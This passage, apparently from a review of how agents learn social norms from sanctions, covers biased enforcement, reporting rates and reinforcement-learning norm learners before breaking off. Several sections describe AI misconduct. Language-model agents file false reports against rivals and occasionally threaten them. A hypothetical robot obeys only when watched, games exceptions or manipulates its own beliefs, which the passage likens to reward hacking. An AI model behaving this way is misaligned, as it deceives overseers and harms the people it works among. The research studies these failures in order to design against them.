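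The programs were only moderately accurate, averaging 71% on a measure that combines precision and recall. A norm that "holds across Reddit" is therefore one that fallible programs predict moderators would enforce. The three readers also failed to identify a norm in 32 of the 100 topics.

Removals are hard to learn from partly because, unlike reprimands, they come without an explanation. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) released removed comments as training data in *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, but they had no record of why moderators had removed any of them. The surrounding conversation is missing too, so a remark that was offensive only in context looks harmless. Removals also can't reveal what Chandrasekharan and colleagues call passive norms, such as a ban on spoilers in a subreddit where nobody has ever posted one.

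A program can also learn too broad a rule from removals. One of the eight general norms forbids abusing or criticising moderators. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained newer programs on the same removals, then generated 50 comments that contained the word "mod" without criticising anyone. Sixteen of 60 programs marked all 50 for removal.

Those programs may have learned something true, since moderators in some subreddits seem intolerant of any mention of themselves. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the dataset that contained the word. But the dataset has equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, whereas moderators normally remove only about 5% of comments. If 90% of mentions in the dataset were removed, the word is nine times as common in removed comments as in surviving ones. At a normal removal rate,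 the odds that moderators remove a mention are then 9 × 5/95, which is a probability of about 32%. That is still high, but a learner that treated 90% as the probability of removal would greatly overestimate it.

*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that in the average community, moderators remove 102 posts or comments that don't mention them for each one that does. Silencing critics is therefore a small part of their work. Criticism could still be likely to be removed if members seldom mention moderators.

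### Checking what moderators left up

Finding out what moderators miss requires reading the comments they left up. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, did this for the eight general norms in 97 of the subreddits. Programs trained on removals flagged suspicious comments, and paid annotators judged a sample of those. In one round of the calculation for a subreddit about videos, the programs had flagged 25% of the surviving comments. About 20% of the flagged comments broke a norm, as did about 1% of the unflagged ones, so nearly 6% of the surviving comments were violations (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.01).

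Across all 97 subreddits, Park and colleagues estimate that moderators removed about 5% of violations in 2016–17 and 10% in December 2020. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and misogynistic or vulgar slurs. A learner that used removal rates to judge how much each offence matters would conclude that these communities mind slurs less than pornographic links. That could be true, but the links may also be easier for automatic filters to catch.

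The audit separately measures how often moderators enforce these norms, but it is not separate evidence that the norms exist, because Park and colleagues took their list of norms from the study of removals. An offence that moderators everywhere ignored would not have been on that list.

### What a complaint count measures

In a complaints book, the entries depend on bystanders as well as on offenders. The expected number is roughly:

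**complaints = violations × witnesses per violation × chance that each witness complains**

Suppose the library forbids phone calls in two rooms. These figures are invented:

| | Calls | Witnesses per call | Chance that each complains | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | 30 | 20 | 5% | 30 |
| Group-study room | 200 | 10 | 1% | 20 |

A robot that counted complaints would wrongly infer that calls are more common in the reading room, although the group-study room has almost seven times as many calls. It might also conclude that the ban is weaker in the group-study room. That might be right if people there complain less because they mind less, but they may not know where the complaints book is.

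Willingness to object also changes with how common the offence is. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Costliness and Social Context Shape Punishment and Partner Rejection Decisions*, asked 543 people to imagine colleagues who weren't pulling their weight, such as a lawyer who did no extra work on a shared case. In the first of three studies, participants were about 1.3 points more inclined, on a nine-point scale, to punish or drop the colleague if 85 out of 100 new recruits did the extra work than if only 15 did. The effect was stronger for dropping the colleague than for punishing. If readers react to phone calls in the same way, complaints will rise more slowly than calls do. But the cases were imaginary, and people may not see slack work as wrong when most others slack too.

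### Repeat reports of the same incident

City governments have this problem with fallen trees. If one neighbourhood reports fewer of them, it may have fewer, or its residents may be less inclined to report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that nobody can tell these explanations apart from a record that leaves out repeat reports. Their solution is to treat the first report only as proof that the incident exists, and to count the reports that follow:

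**reporting rate = number of repeat reports ÷ total time spent counting them**

The count for each tree starts at the first report and stops when the city inspects the tree or after a fixed period, such as 100 days. Suppose three fallen trees draw one, zero and two repeat reports over 10, 20 and 30 days. That makes three repeat reports in 60 days, or 0.05 a day. If reports arrive at a steady rate, people take 1 / 0.05 = 20 days on average to report a fallen tree for the first time, even though nobody recorded when the trees fell. A badly chosen stopping point can bias this estimate. Someone who always stopped just before the second report would count no repeats, however quickly residents reported.

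Liu and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 reports to New York's parks department and over 900,000 reports to two departments in Chicago. In New York, they estimated these average waits before the first report. Each row compares average-sized trees in the same condition and with the same risk score, but both differ from row to row:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
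| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Trouble with roots, sewers or pavements | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Illegal damage is the only one of these that is clearly a violation, and people in Queens took about twice as long to report it. Across New York, reporting rates were higher in denser, higher-income neighbourhoods and in those with more graduates and more white residents. Earlier researchers had often compared neighbourhoods by how many incidents people reported. In New York, the number of reported incidents per tree was slightly negatively correlated with the estimated reporting rate, so it would have been a poor substitute for that rate.

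The estimated waits in days are less certain than the differences between boroughs. They depend on the assumption that reports arrive at a steady rate, but the model could fit the data only by treating about two thirds of incidents as drawing no repeat reports. Liu and colleagues also checked their estimates against storm damage, where they knew roughly when the trees had fallen.

The method works only if people report independently. It suits reports of a fallen tree that strangers walk past, but not reports of bedbugs in a flat, where the residents talk to each other. The city also has to log repeat reports of the same problem, and analysts should discard repeats from the same caller.

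A phone call is too short to count reports per day, but the robot can use the same idea by counting complaints per call. If each call draws *m* complaints on average and readers complain independently, about 1 − e⁻ᵐ of calls draw at least one. In the example, the reading room's 30 complaints and the group-study room's 20 would each concern about 19 different calls. The reading room therefore has 1.58 complaints for each call complained about, which implies that *m* is 1 and that 63% of calls draw a complaint. The group-study room has 1.05, which implies that *m* is 0.1 and that fewer than 10% do. Dividing 19 by each share recovers the true totals of 30 and 200 calls.

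However, the second estimate depends on a single repeat complaint. If there had been two, the robot would have estimated the total at about 100. The estimate would also be too high if readers did not complain after seeing someone else do so.

Corrections like these have to come first, because later adjustments can preserve the bias. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to New York's complaint system and includes a measure of fairness between neighbourhoods. This measure divides by the number of complaints, so it is affected by any difference in how readily people complain.

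### One rule and two groups

Uneven enforcement does the most damage when it depends on which group a person belongs to, because a learner can mistake group membership for part of the rule. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviews Justin Huang, a marketing researcher whose team studied over a hundred Reddit communities. The team found that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. Huang warns that such forums distort people's idea of what is normal, and they would distort a learner's idea in the same way.

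Suppose students make 100 calls in the library's reading room and professors make another 100. Calls are forbidden to everyone, but librarians enforce the ban against 21% of students' calls and only 1% of professors'. The rate of non-normative punishment is still 1%. The robot sees about 22 students and two professors reprimanded, and compares the hypotheses "nobody may phone" and "students may not phone".

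Under both hypotheses, students are forbidden to phone, so only the professors' 100 calls, two of which drew reprimands, help the robot to choose between them. If only students are forbidden to phone, each professor's call has a 1% chance of drawing a stray reprimand. If nobody may phone, the chance depends on the enforcement rate the robot assumes.

- **With 11% for both groups:** the chance is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.11 = 0.1189. The evidence favours "students may not phone" by (0.01 / 0.1189)² × (0.99 / 0.8811)⁹⁸, or about 645 to 1.
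- **With the true rate of 1% for professors:** the chance is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. The evidence favours "nobody may phone" by (0.0199 / 0.01)² × (0.9801 / 0.99)⁹⁸, or about 1.5 to 1.

The 11% is the true average for the two groups, and a robot that pooled all 200 calls would estimate almost exactly that. With 11% enforcement, the robot expects about 12 reprimands for professors, so seeing only two makes it nearly certain that professors are exempt. Another 100 calls with the same result would raise its odds in favour of this false rule to over 400,000 to 1.

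A robot that knows the true rates avoids this mistake but learns very slowly. It would need to see about 1,000 calls by professors, with 20 reprimands, to favour the general rule by 50 to 1.

### Sanctions that misstate the norm

In the two-group example, the librarians don't sanction professors, but they are right about what is forbidden. In other cases, people sanction someone who has done nothing wrong, or enforce a rule that they themselves dislike.

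Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) demonstrated biased enforcement in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* by running the same experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world. Players could contribute money to a project that benefited everyone in their team, then pay to reduce each other's earnings. In some places they punished only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, sometimes so heavily that punishment no longer increased cooperation. Punishment of high contributors was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

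If people punish generous and selfish acts equally often, a punishment has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of which is forbidden. But a learner that expects a non-normative punishment rate of 1% and an enforcement rate of 20% would multiply the odds of a ban on generosity by about 21 each time it saw somebody punished for a large contribution. A designer can't correct this by assuming more random noise everywhere, because the punishment is aimed at particular people. Some of it may be revenge for earlier punishments. Some communities might also disapprove of people who outdo everybody else, and they would then have a real norm against large contributions, even though it doesn't help the project.

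The second problem is that people sometimes enforce a norm they privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, using a wine tasting and the evaluation of an academic text. Participants who had gone along with the group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed. Willer and colleagues argue that people do this to show that they conformed out of conviction. In a third experiment, observers took enforcement as a sign of genuine support, and a robot could make the same mistake.

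Suppose readers hush each other's calls mainly to look studious, and almost nobody minds a quiet call. The robot would be right to expect a reprimand, and there is a norm in the sense that readers hold each other to it. But the robot would be wrong to infer that readers share the view that calls are bad. It could find this out by asking readers in private, or by checking whether they object less when nobody else can hear them.

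The last problem is strategic accusation, in which someone reports an innocent rival to gain an advantage. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied this among language-model agents in three simulations: social media marketing, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. The agents knew the norms and could report each other for breaking them. Half were inclined to misbehave, in some cases because the researchers had trained them on unrelated material such as bad medical advice. Under the simplest system, any report removed the accused agent.

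In the first two settings, the agents trained on bad material filed many false reports against competitors without being trained or told to. The system then removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as badly behaved ones. In the fishery, however, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives, since removing any competitor helps a marketer, whereas an agent that fishes benefits most from removing those who overfish. A learner should therefore ask what the accuser stands to gain, as it would with an authority that profits from its own punishments.

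### Which corrections work

The robot could correct for the librarians' leniency by using a separate enforcement rate for each group, but it has to estimate those rates. It can't estimate the professors' rate from their phone calls without first assuming that the phone ban covers them. It could instead use a rule that it knows applies to everyone, such as a posted ban on food. If librarians reprimand students for 20% of their snacks and professors for 1%, they are probably lenient towards professors about phones too, though the enforcement rate for one rule is only a rough guide to the rate for another.

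Without such a guide, the robot can again treat the rate as unknown. If it considers rates of 1%, 11% and 21% equally likely for professors, the two reprimands favour the false rule by only about 2 to 1, instead of 645 to 1. They still favour the false rule, but a few pieces of better evidence could outweigh them.

Scoring the reliability of enforcers works against false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt's simpler scoring system starts every agent at two thirds and updates it like this:

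**reliability = (2 + valid reports) / (3 + valid reports + false reports)**

Reports from agents with low scores count for less. The weakness is that an agent can mix true and false reports and keep a respectable score. In a stricter version, each false report costs more than the one before. If the first counts as three false reports, the second as six and the third as nine, the two versions give very different scores:

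| Reports filed | Simple score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 valid, 3 false | 56% | 21% |
| 30 valid, 30 false | 51% | 2% |

Ye and Steinhardt compared five systems in 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. The stricter score came first or second in 11 of them, though no system was best in every combination. A system that expelled anyone whose report failed a check treated honest mistakes as harshly as deliberate abuse. It did very well against the most aggressive accusers, but worse than chance in one combination.

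These systems depend on a checker that already knows the norms. A newcomer inferring a norm can't check whether a reported violation is valid, but it can score people on how they apply rules it already knows. The newcomer should not score them by how often they accuse people with good reputations if those reputations also come from accusations, because a group of accusers could then make each other look reliable.

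Reliability scores also don't correct for the lenient librarians. Apart from an occasional stray reprimand, they reprimand only people who have broken the rule, so they would score very well. Their bias lies in the reprimands they don't give, which the formula doesn't count.

An independent audit can reveal both kinds of bias, provided that complaints don't determine what the auditors look at. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) combines 9.6 million reports from New York residents with about a million city inspections, and treats the inspections as unbiased. To justify this, the researchers discarded inspections that residents' reports had triggered. For rats, for example, they kept only scheduled block-by-block inspections. The drawback is that the inspections cover only five kinds of problem, while the reports cover 139.

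Auditors also have to account for differences in how groups behave. *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation* distinguishes two criteria. Independence requires moderators to remove the same share of comments from each political side. Separation requires them to remove the same share of equally objectionable comments from each side. If students make ten times as many calls as professors, fair librarians will reprimand more students, and the independence criterion would wrongly indicate bias. Separation is the better test for the robot, but it needs a judgement of each act that doesn't come from the enforcers being tested.

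The robot could get one by playing recorded calls to readers without revealing who made them, and asking privately whether each call was acceptable. This would show whether readers object to the call itself. To find out whether they make an exception for professors, the robot would have to play the same recording to different readers, telling some that the caller was a professor and others that he was a student. Suppose 85% of readers would object to the professor's call if the ban covered him, and 10% if it did not. Four objections out of five answers would then favour the general rule by about 870 to 1, enough to outweigh the mistaken 645 to 1.

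### When bias and a discriminatory rule look the same

In some cases, the robot cannot learn from any number of reprimands whether librarians are biased or the rule itself discriminates. If the ban covers everyone, yet librarians never enforce it against professors, professors receive only stray reprimands, the same ones they would receive if the ban covered only students.

A little enforcement against professors doesn't necessarily help the robot learn that the ban covers them. In the example, professors have a 1.99% chance of a reprimand for each call. If the ban covered only students, professors would face almost the same chance, 2%, if librarians gave them stray reprimands at twice the rate the robot assumes. The robot could try to measure the stray rate by watching how often librarians reprimand professors for harmless things like turning a page, but a call might irritate a librarian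 more easily even if no rule forbids either.

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) mentions two ways that researchers handle such uncertainty. They can calculate a range of possible answers instead of a single estimate, or use sensitivity analysis to find how bad the measurements would have to be to explain away a result. In the library, the two reprimands favour "students may not phone" only if librarians would enforce a general ban against more than about 2.5% of professors' calls. Below that rate, the reprimands favour the general ban, but never by more than about 1.5 to 1. The robot can't settle the question, but it can report that its conclusion depends on this enforcement rate.

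Under Leibo and colleagues' definition of a norm, if people throughout the community reliably punish students and spare professors, that pattern is the norm, and the robot has nothing more to learn on this question. Under Malle and colleagues' definition, the robot still has to find out what people demand of professors. The choice of definition hardly matters for predicting who will get into trouble. It matters a great deal if the robot's job includes reporting callers, because a robot that reported only students would help enforce a rule that the community may not hold.

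Professors' behaviour is an unreliable clue to whether the ban covers them. A professor who apologises when a librarian catches his eye probably thinks that it does, but one who phones openly may only have learned that nobody will stop him. Librarians' explanations are more useful. If a librarian tells the robot that professors are allowed to take calls, the rule probably exempts them. If she says that a professor shouldn't be on the phone but she doesn't dare tell him, the rule covers him too and its enforcement is biased.

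## Reinforcement learners that predict sanctions and act on the predictions

The methods so far give the library robot a degree of belief in each rule, but most do not specify how it should act on those beliefs. Reinforcement learning researchers have built agents that learn what their group punishes while changing their behaviour in response.

### An agent that copies its group's disapproval

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, describe simulated agents that share a small world and can zap each other with a beam. There are no rules at the start. Each agent learns as follows:

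1. The game publishes a record of every moment at which one agent had another in range of its beam. The record includes what the first agent saw and whether it fired.
2. Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from an image whether the group would punish the agent in it.
3. When an agent zaps another, it earns a bonus if its classifier's output for that scene is at least 0.5, and pays a penalty if the output is lower. In the main experiments the penalty was twice the bonus. Holding fire earns nothing.
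4. The agent learns to maximise these bonuses plus its points from the game. Zaps cost their target time and points, so it also learns to avoid whatever the others zap.
5. After 50 million steps, the researchers stop the classifiers from learning any further.

Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to a shared database of drivers' honking. Each honk counts as disapproval, and each moment when a driver could have honked but didn't counts as approval.

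Counting silence as approval ought to fail wherever people let most violations pass. If readers object to 5% of phone calls, a classifier trained on the raw record would output about 0.05 for a call and never reach 0.5. But the researchers gave punished and unpunished moments equal total weight in training. An ideal classifier's output is then:

**output = share of punished moments that look like this ÷ (that share + share of unpunished moments that look like this)**

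The output exceeds 0.5 whenever people punish a scene more often than average. Suppose calls make up 10% of what readers see each other do, and readers object to 5% of calls and 0.5% of other actions. Calls then account for 53% of the objections but under 10% of the silences, so the output for a call is about 0.85.

The drawback of this weighting is that some behavior nearly always draws more zaps than average. In a group with no norms, a few extra zaps by chance could mark a behavior as disapproved, and the bonuses would then encourage everyone to punish it. Vinitsky and colleagues observed such a bandwagon effect, in which weak patterns in the agents' early, random zapping grew into norms.

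### Different groups, different norms

In the first of their two games, 16 agents grow red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. But half the agents get double points for red berries and the other half for green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so agents are tempted to leave it to others. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which lets the others see who has been planting and which colour.

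The second game has a river with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, so agents have to agree on which to clean up.

For comparison, the researchers ran both games with agents that used the same learning algorithm, A3C, but had no classifier or bonuses. Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the river game, groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. In the berry game, the leading colour came to fill more than half the field on average. Agents with classifiers zapped about as often as the comparison agents in the berry game and more often in the river game, so the gain must have come from how they used the beam, not from zapping less.

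Separate groups settled on different colours, and some settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue and zap idlers early, their classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved. A newcomer that had learned its norms in a red group would therefore have been punished in a blue one.

In further tests in the river game, agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves earned less than those with the full public record, but still beat the comparison agents. When the researchers let the classifiers go on learning, earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers are not sure why. One possibility is that once agents stopped doing what the group punished, the record no longer contained examples of it, and the classifiers stopped predicting punishment for it. A robot in a library where nobody makes phone calls could unlearn the ban on them in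 the same way.

The classifier also can't distinguish disapproval from self-interest. Agents sometimes zap each other only to reach a berry, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that one of the first patterns the classifiers learned may have been zapping a competitor for food. Because each classifier works from a single image, it can learn only norms whose violations show up in one image, such as a ban on holding a phone, but not a duty to return a locker key.

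People seem to learn about enforcement from each other too. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines whether people who watch others punish certain violations learn general rules of enforcement and apply them to new violations.

### Practice with silly rules

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the rules in advance and studied how agents learned to enforce and obey them. Agents earned four points for each berry they ate, but one colour of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent began earning only one point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many others, so it was hard to learn which berry had caused the drop.

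Zapping another agent cost the shooter 20 points and the target 35. If an agent ate a forbidden berry, however, it changed colour in the eyes of the others, though not in its own. Zapping a marked agent earned the shooter 15 points. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

| Condition | Forbidden berries | Did agents learn to avoid the poison? |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | No |
| Important rule | The poisonous one | Yes |
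| Silly rule | The poisonous one and a harmless one | Yes, and more quickly |

Groups with either set of rules ended up earning more than groups with none, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. Surprisingly, groups that had a pointless "silly rule" as well as the important rule earned more than groups with only the important rule in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten training periods. The difference in the sixth period was not statistically significant after correcting for the ten tests.

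Köster and colleagues explain that agents enforce every rule in the same way, by spotting a marked agent, chasing it and aiming the beam, but to obey they must learn to recognise each forbidden berry. A second ban produces more violators early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing, so they then punish violations of either rule more quickly and reliably. Later in training, agents with the silly rule ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents without it, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

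The researchers tested what individual agents had learned by putting each in an otherwise empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule punished the marked agent more readily and avoided the poisonous berry more. Among populations with only the important rule, those that were quicker to punish early in training tended to be less drawn to the poison later (a correlation of −0.86). With the silly rule the correlation was weaker (−0.46) and not statistically significant.

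In the library, a rule that umbrellas must hang on the left-hand pegs might similarly give staff practice at speaking up and make them more willing to object to phone calls. It could also help a newcomer such as the robot, which could learn from staff reactions to misplaced umbrellas roughly how often they object to rule-breaking. Köster and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which silly rules helped individuals judge more accurately whether their society enforced its rules.

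Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not establish why real societies have so many silly rules. They chose the rules, made every violation visible and gave agents large rewards for punishing. The agents had to learn how to punish, but they didn't have to work out what the group considered wrong.

### Why a harmful rule can last

The incentives that sustain a useful rule do not depend on its usefulness. An agent in the berry experiment gains 4 points by eating a forbidden berry and loses 35 if another agent zaps it, so it does better to leave the berry alone once the chance of a zap exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. This threshold is the same whether the berry is poisonous or harmless, and so is the punisher's 15-point reward. If agents zap half of all violators, an agent does better to obey any rule that requires it to give up fewer than 17.5 points.

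Vinitsky and colleagues' agents get bonuses for agreeing with the group, but the group may be wrong. The researchers warn that in some games, such agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. Stopping the classifiers from learning adds another risk, because it preserves the group's early judgements. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots that can't discard outdated norms quickly may perpetuate them. If the library decided to allow calls, a robot with a frozen classifier would keep hushing callers.

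A bad norm can even last without punishment. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses norms as correlated equilibria, in which everyone acts on a signal and nobody can gain by ignoring it while the others follow it. The main example is a crossroads where two drivers each choose to stop or go. Payoffs that fit this game would give each driver 3 if both stop and 0 if both go. If only one stops, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

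Suppose a traffic light always shows red to one driver and green to the other. The driver facing red gets 1 by stopping and would get 0 by going, and the driver facing green gets 4 by going and would get 3 by stopping, so neither has a reason to disobey. The same would be true if everyone went on red and stopped on green. It would also be true if students always stopped for professors, although students would then get 1 every time instead of the 2.5 they would average with a fair light.

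The robot therefore can't assume that a stable norm is good, but a designer could give it a separate standard for judging norms. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) adds an ethics module to agents that learn norms from each other. The module draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the worst off. By that standard, the fair light is better than the rule about professors, because the worse-off drivers get 2.5 instead of 1.

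### From blank slates to language models

These agents started with no knowledge of the world and had to learn even how to aim. More recent work often starts from language models, which already encode a great deal about human customs. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) recall that AI safety researchers asked in 2016 how a cleaning robot could tell that it should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. A language model can already predict that somebody is likely to want the phone back but not the wrapper.

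Joel Leibo worked on both earlier experiments, but the theory he and his colleagues published in 2026 departs from the approach used in them. They object that models built on rewards depend on numbers the modeller has to choose, and that small changes to those numbers can reverse the results. For example, if zapping a marked agent had lost the berry-eaters 5 points instead of earning them 15, they would have had no direct reason to punish anyone. In the newer theory, people in effect ask themselves what someone like them would normally do in their position, and fill in the answer much as a language model continues a text. Past sanctions shape the answer without having to be added up as rewards.

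However, knowing a norm doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language-model agents played a game in which each could contribute tokens to a common pool or keep them. Every round, they also chose between a group whose members could punish each other and one without sanctions. According to the paper's subtitle, reasoning models "become free-riders".

Ye and Steinhardt observed false reports among language-model agents, which suggests a weakness in Vinitsky and colleagues' design. That design learns from every zap in the public record, so it would also learn from malicious ones. *NormGym*, also from 2026, returns to the original problem by having a newcomer infer a hidden norm from public sanctions.

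### Turning a belief into a constraint

Suppose the library robot could get its missing book by phoning from the reading room, taking a shortcut through the staff corridor, or waiting at the front desk for a librarian. Faster plans are worth more, but each might break a rule. The 79% is the robot's belief after it heard a librarian send a caller outside, and the other figures are invented.

| Plan | Value | Probability that a rule forbids it |
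|---|---|---|
| Phone from the reading room | 10 | 79% |
| Use the staff corridor | 7 | 30% |
| Wait at the front desk | 3 | 5% |

One way to choose is to subtract a penalty weighted by probability. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define an agent's reward in this way. For a plan that might break one rule, it comes to:

**score = value of the plan − probability that it is forbidden × cost of a violation**

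If the penalty for a violation is 10, phoning scores 10 − 7.9 = 2.1, the corridor scores 7 − 3 = 4 and waiting scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the robot takes the corridor.

A probability threshold is simpler. The robot rules out every plan whose probability of being forbidden is above some limit, and picks the most valuable of the rest. With a limit of 50%, it rules out phoning and takes the corridor, but with a limit of 95%, it rules out nothing and phones. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer used a threshold to decide which norms to follow, because averaging over every possible combination of norms would have taken too much computation. When planning, it then applied a large penalty to violations of the norms it had accepted.

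The remaining method is to obey a fixed number of the highest-ranked norms, as Cranefield and colleagues' learner did after ranking norms by their odds. With the top two, the robot can't phone or use the corridor, so it waits, but with the top three it has no plan left.

All three methods can be reasonable here, but they respond differently when the situation changes:

| Method | Original choice | If every plan is worth twice as much | If every probability is a tenth as high |
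|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 per violation | Corridor | Phone | Phone |
| Threshold of 50% | Corridor | Corridor | Phone |
| Top two norms | Wait | Wait | Wait |

The robot weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the benefit of phoning, so how sure it must be of a ban before it refrains depends on the stakes. When the book matters enough, it phones even though it is 79% sure that it shouldn't. This makes sense for minor rules, and a designer can guard against it for serious ones by raising the penalty. If waiting were certainly allowed, a robot with a penalty of 10 would phone rather than wait whenever the probability of a ban on phoning was below 70%. With a penalty of 100, it would do so only below 7%.

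A fixed threshold is closer to a constraint, because no goal is valuable enough to override it. But with a threshold of 50%, the robot treats an act with a 51% chance of being forbidden as certainly forbidden and one with a 49% chance as certainly allowed, however bad the violation would be. It could instead use a low threshold for acts that might hurt someone and a high one for breaches of etiquette.

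Ranking is the crudest method because it ignores how high the probabilities are. The robot would wait even if it were only 8% sure of the ban on calls. Ranking suits a learner that can order its candidate norms but whose probabilities are unreliable, provided that obeying a false norm does little harm. A threshold requires reliable probabilities, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer was confident of many norms that did not exist.

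A learner could instead put compliance first and use a plan's value only to break ties. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes an earlier design that adds a moral score to the reward, and another that learns to earn rewards while giving priority to the norms. Strict priority would make the library robot wait, because waiting is the plan least likely to break a rule. But it would also make the robot give up a very valuable plan to reduce the risk of a violation from 5% to 4.9%, so in practice the robot would need to tolerate small differences in risk.

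### Obeying the rule or avoiding the librarian

A robot that tries to avoid punishment may behave like one that tries to obey the rules, as long as somebody is watching. Suppose the staff corridor is closed, so the robot must either phone or wait. The robot that avoids punishment loses 20 points for each reprimand and expects a reprimand for 40% of its calls when a librarian is in the room. The robot that obeys the rules loses 10 points for each violation, seen or unseen, and is still 79% sure that calls are forbidden.

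| What the robot minimises | Score for phoning with a librarian present | Score for phoning with nobody nearby | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment | 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Expected violations | 10 − 0.79 × 10 = 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Both robots wait while the librarian is there. When she leaves, the one that minimises punishment makes its call.

The older reinforcement learners are prone to this behaviour, because they comply only to avoid being zapped. In Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, an idle agent could plant a single berry just before it met the others, to look as if it had been working. A classifier that predicts punishment from everything about a scene, including who is present, would have the same flaw, because it could learn that calls are fine when the front desk is empty.

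Part of the answer is to change what the classifier predicts. Vinitsky and colleagues' public record includes only moments when somebody was in a position to punish, so their classifiers estimate how an observer would react to an act, rather than how likely the act is to be seen. The library robot could likewise estimate how an observer would react to a call that nobody will hear.

The other part is to separate evidence of what is forbidden from the motivation to comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions provide both, but that designers can often build the motivation into a machine. In their formula, the penalty for a violation depends on what the agent did, not on who saw it. A robot built this way can learn from a reprimand that calls are forbidden, and then avoid them for that reason even when no one can reprimand it.

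The penalty depends on how strongly the robot believes in the rule, so a robot that planned far enough ahead could still gain by weakening its own belief. It might make calls in empty rooms and count the silence as permission, or discourage people from complaining. Some of Ye and Steinhardt's badly trained agents did try to threaten competitors, though rarely. The robot should therefore learn nothing from silence when there was no witness. It should also score its plans by its current beliefs, so that it gains nothing by changing them.

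A robot can also exploit exceptions. If the library allowed calls in emergencies, for example, a robot might set off the fire alarm so that it could phone the stockroom. Alcaraz calls the gaming of norms "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward in a way its designer didn't intend. His tests distinguish cases where the agent itself makes a norm stop applying from cases where something else does. But it would be too strict to ignore every exception the robot created, because a reader who books a phone booth also creates the condition that makes her call acceptable.

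To find out which kind of robot they have, the library staff could check how much its obedience depends on the consequences. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes a similar measure for people, treating their motivation as more intrinsic the less their compliance varies with external reward. But comparing the robot's behaviour in full and empty rooms could mislead the staff, because a call in an empty room may be acceptable if the rule exists to protect people who are reading. A better test is to put the robot near a reader who is disturbed by calls but too shy to complain. A robot that only avoids punishment will phone there, unlike one that follows the rule.

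## Tests of language-model agents in communities with hidden rules

A language model controlling the library robot would probably make no phone calls in the reading room even on its first day, because its training data includes plenty about libraries. Its good behaviour would therefore be very little evidence that it can learn from a reprimand. Researchers test this ability by putting models into simulated communities with rules that no model could have read about and checking whether the models work out the rules.

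This ability is called normative competence. *NormGym* takes its definition from earlier work by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and co-author of the paper, and others. A normatively competent agent detects social sanctions, works out which behaviour provoked them, and adjusts its own behaviour accordingly. This includes sanctioning others as well as obeying, so a fully competent library robot would also know when to object to somebody else's call. Tests so far have measured only whether a newcomer obeys.

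The hidden rules are deliberately pointless, like the silly rule in Köster and colleagues' berry experiment. This stops a model from guessing them, but it also makes them harder to learn in one respect than the rules of a real library. A robot told that "people are reading" can work out what else would disturb readers, but no such reason would help it predict that people in orange shirts must leave by the left-hand door.

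### A café with an unwritten rule

In the *NormGym* test, a newcomer enters a simulated café where five to nine other agents are moving around a grid. It has two goals to reach in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The other agents follow a hidden norm, except for one that ignores it, so that the newcomer always has some violations to learn from. A red cross appears for one step on anyone who breaks the norm. The test runs as follows:

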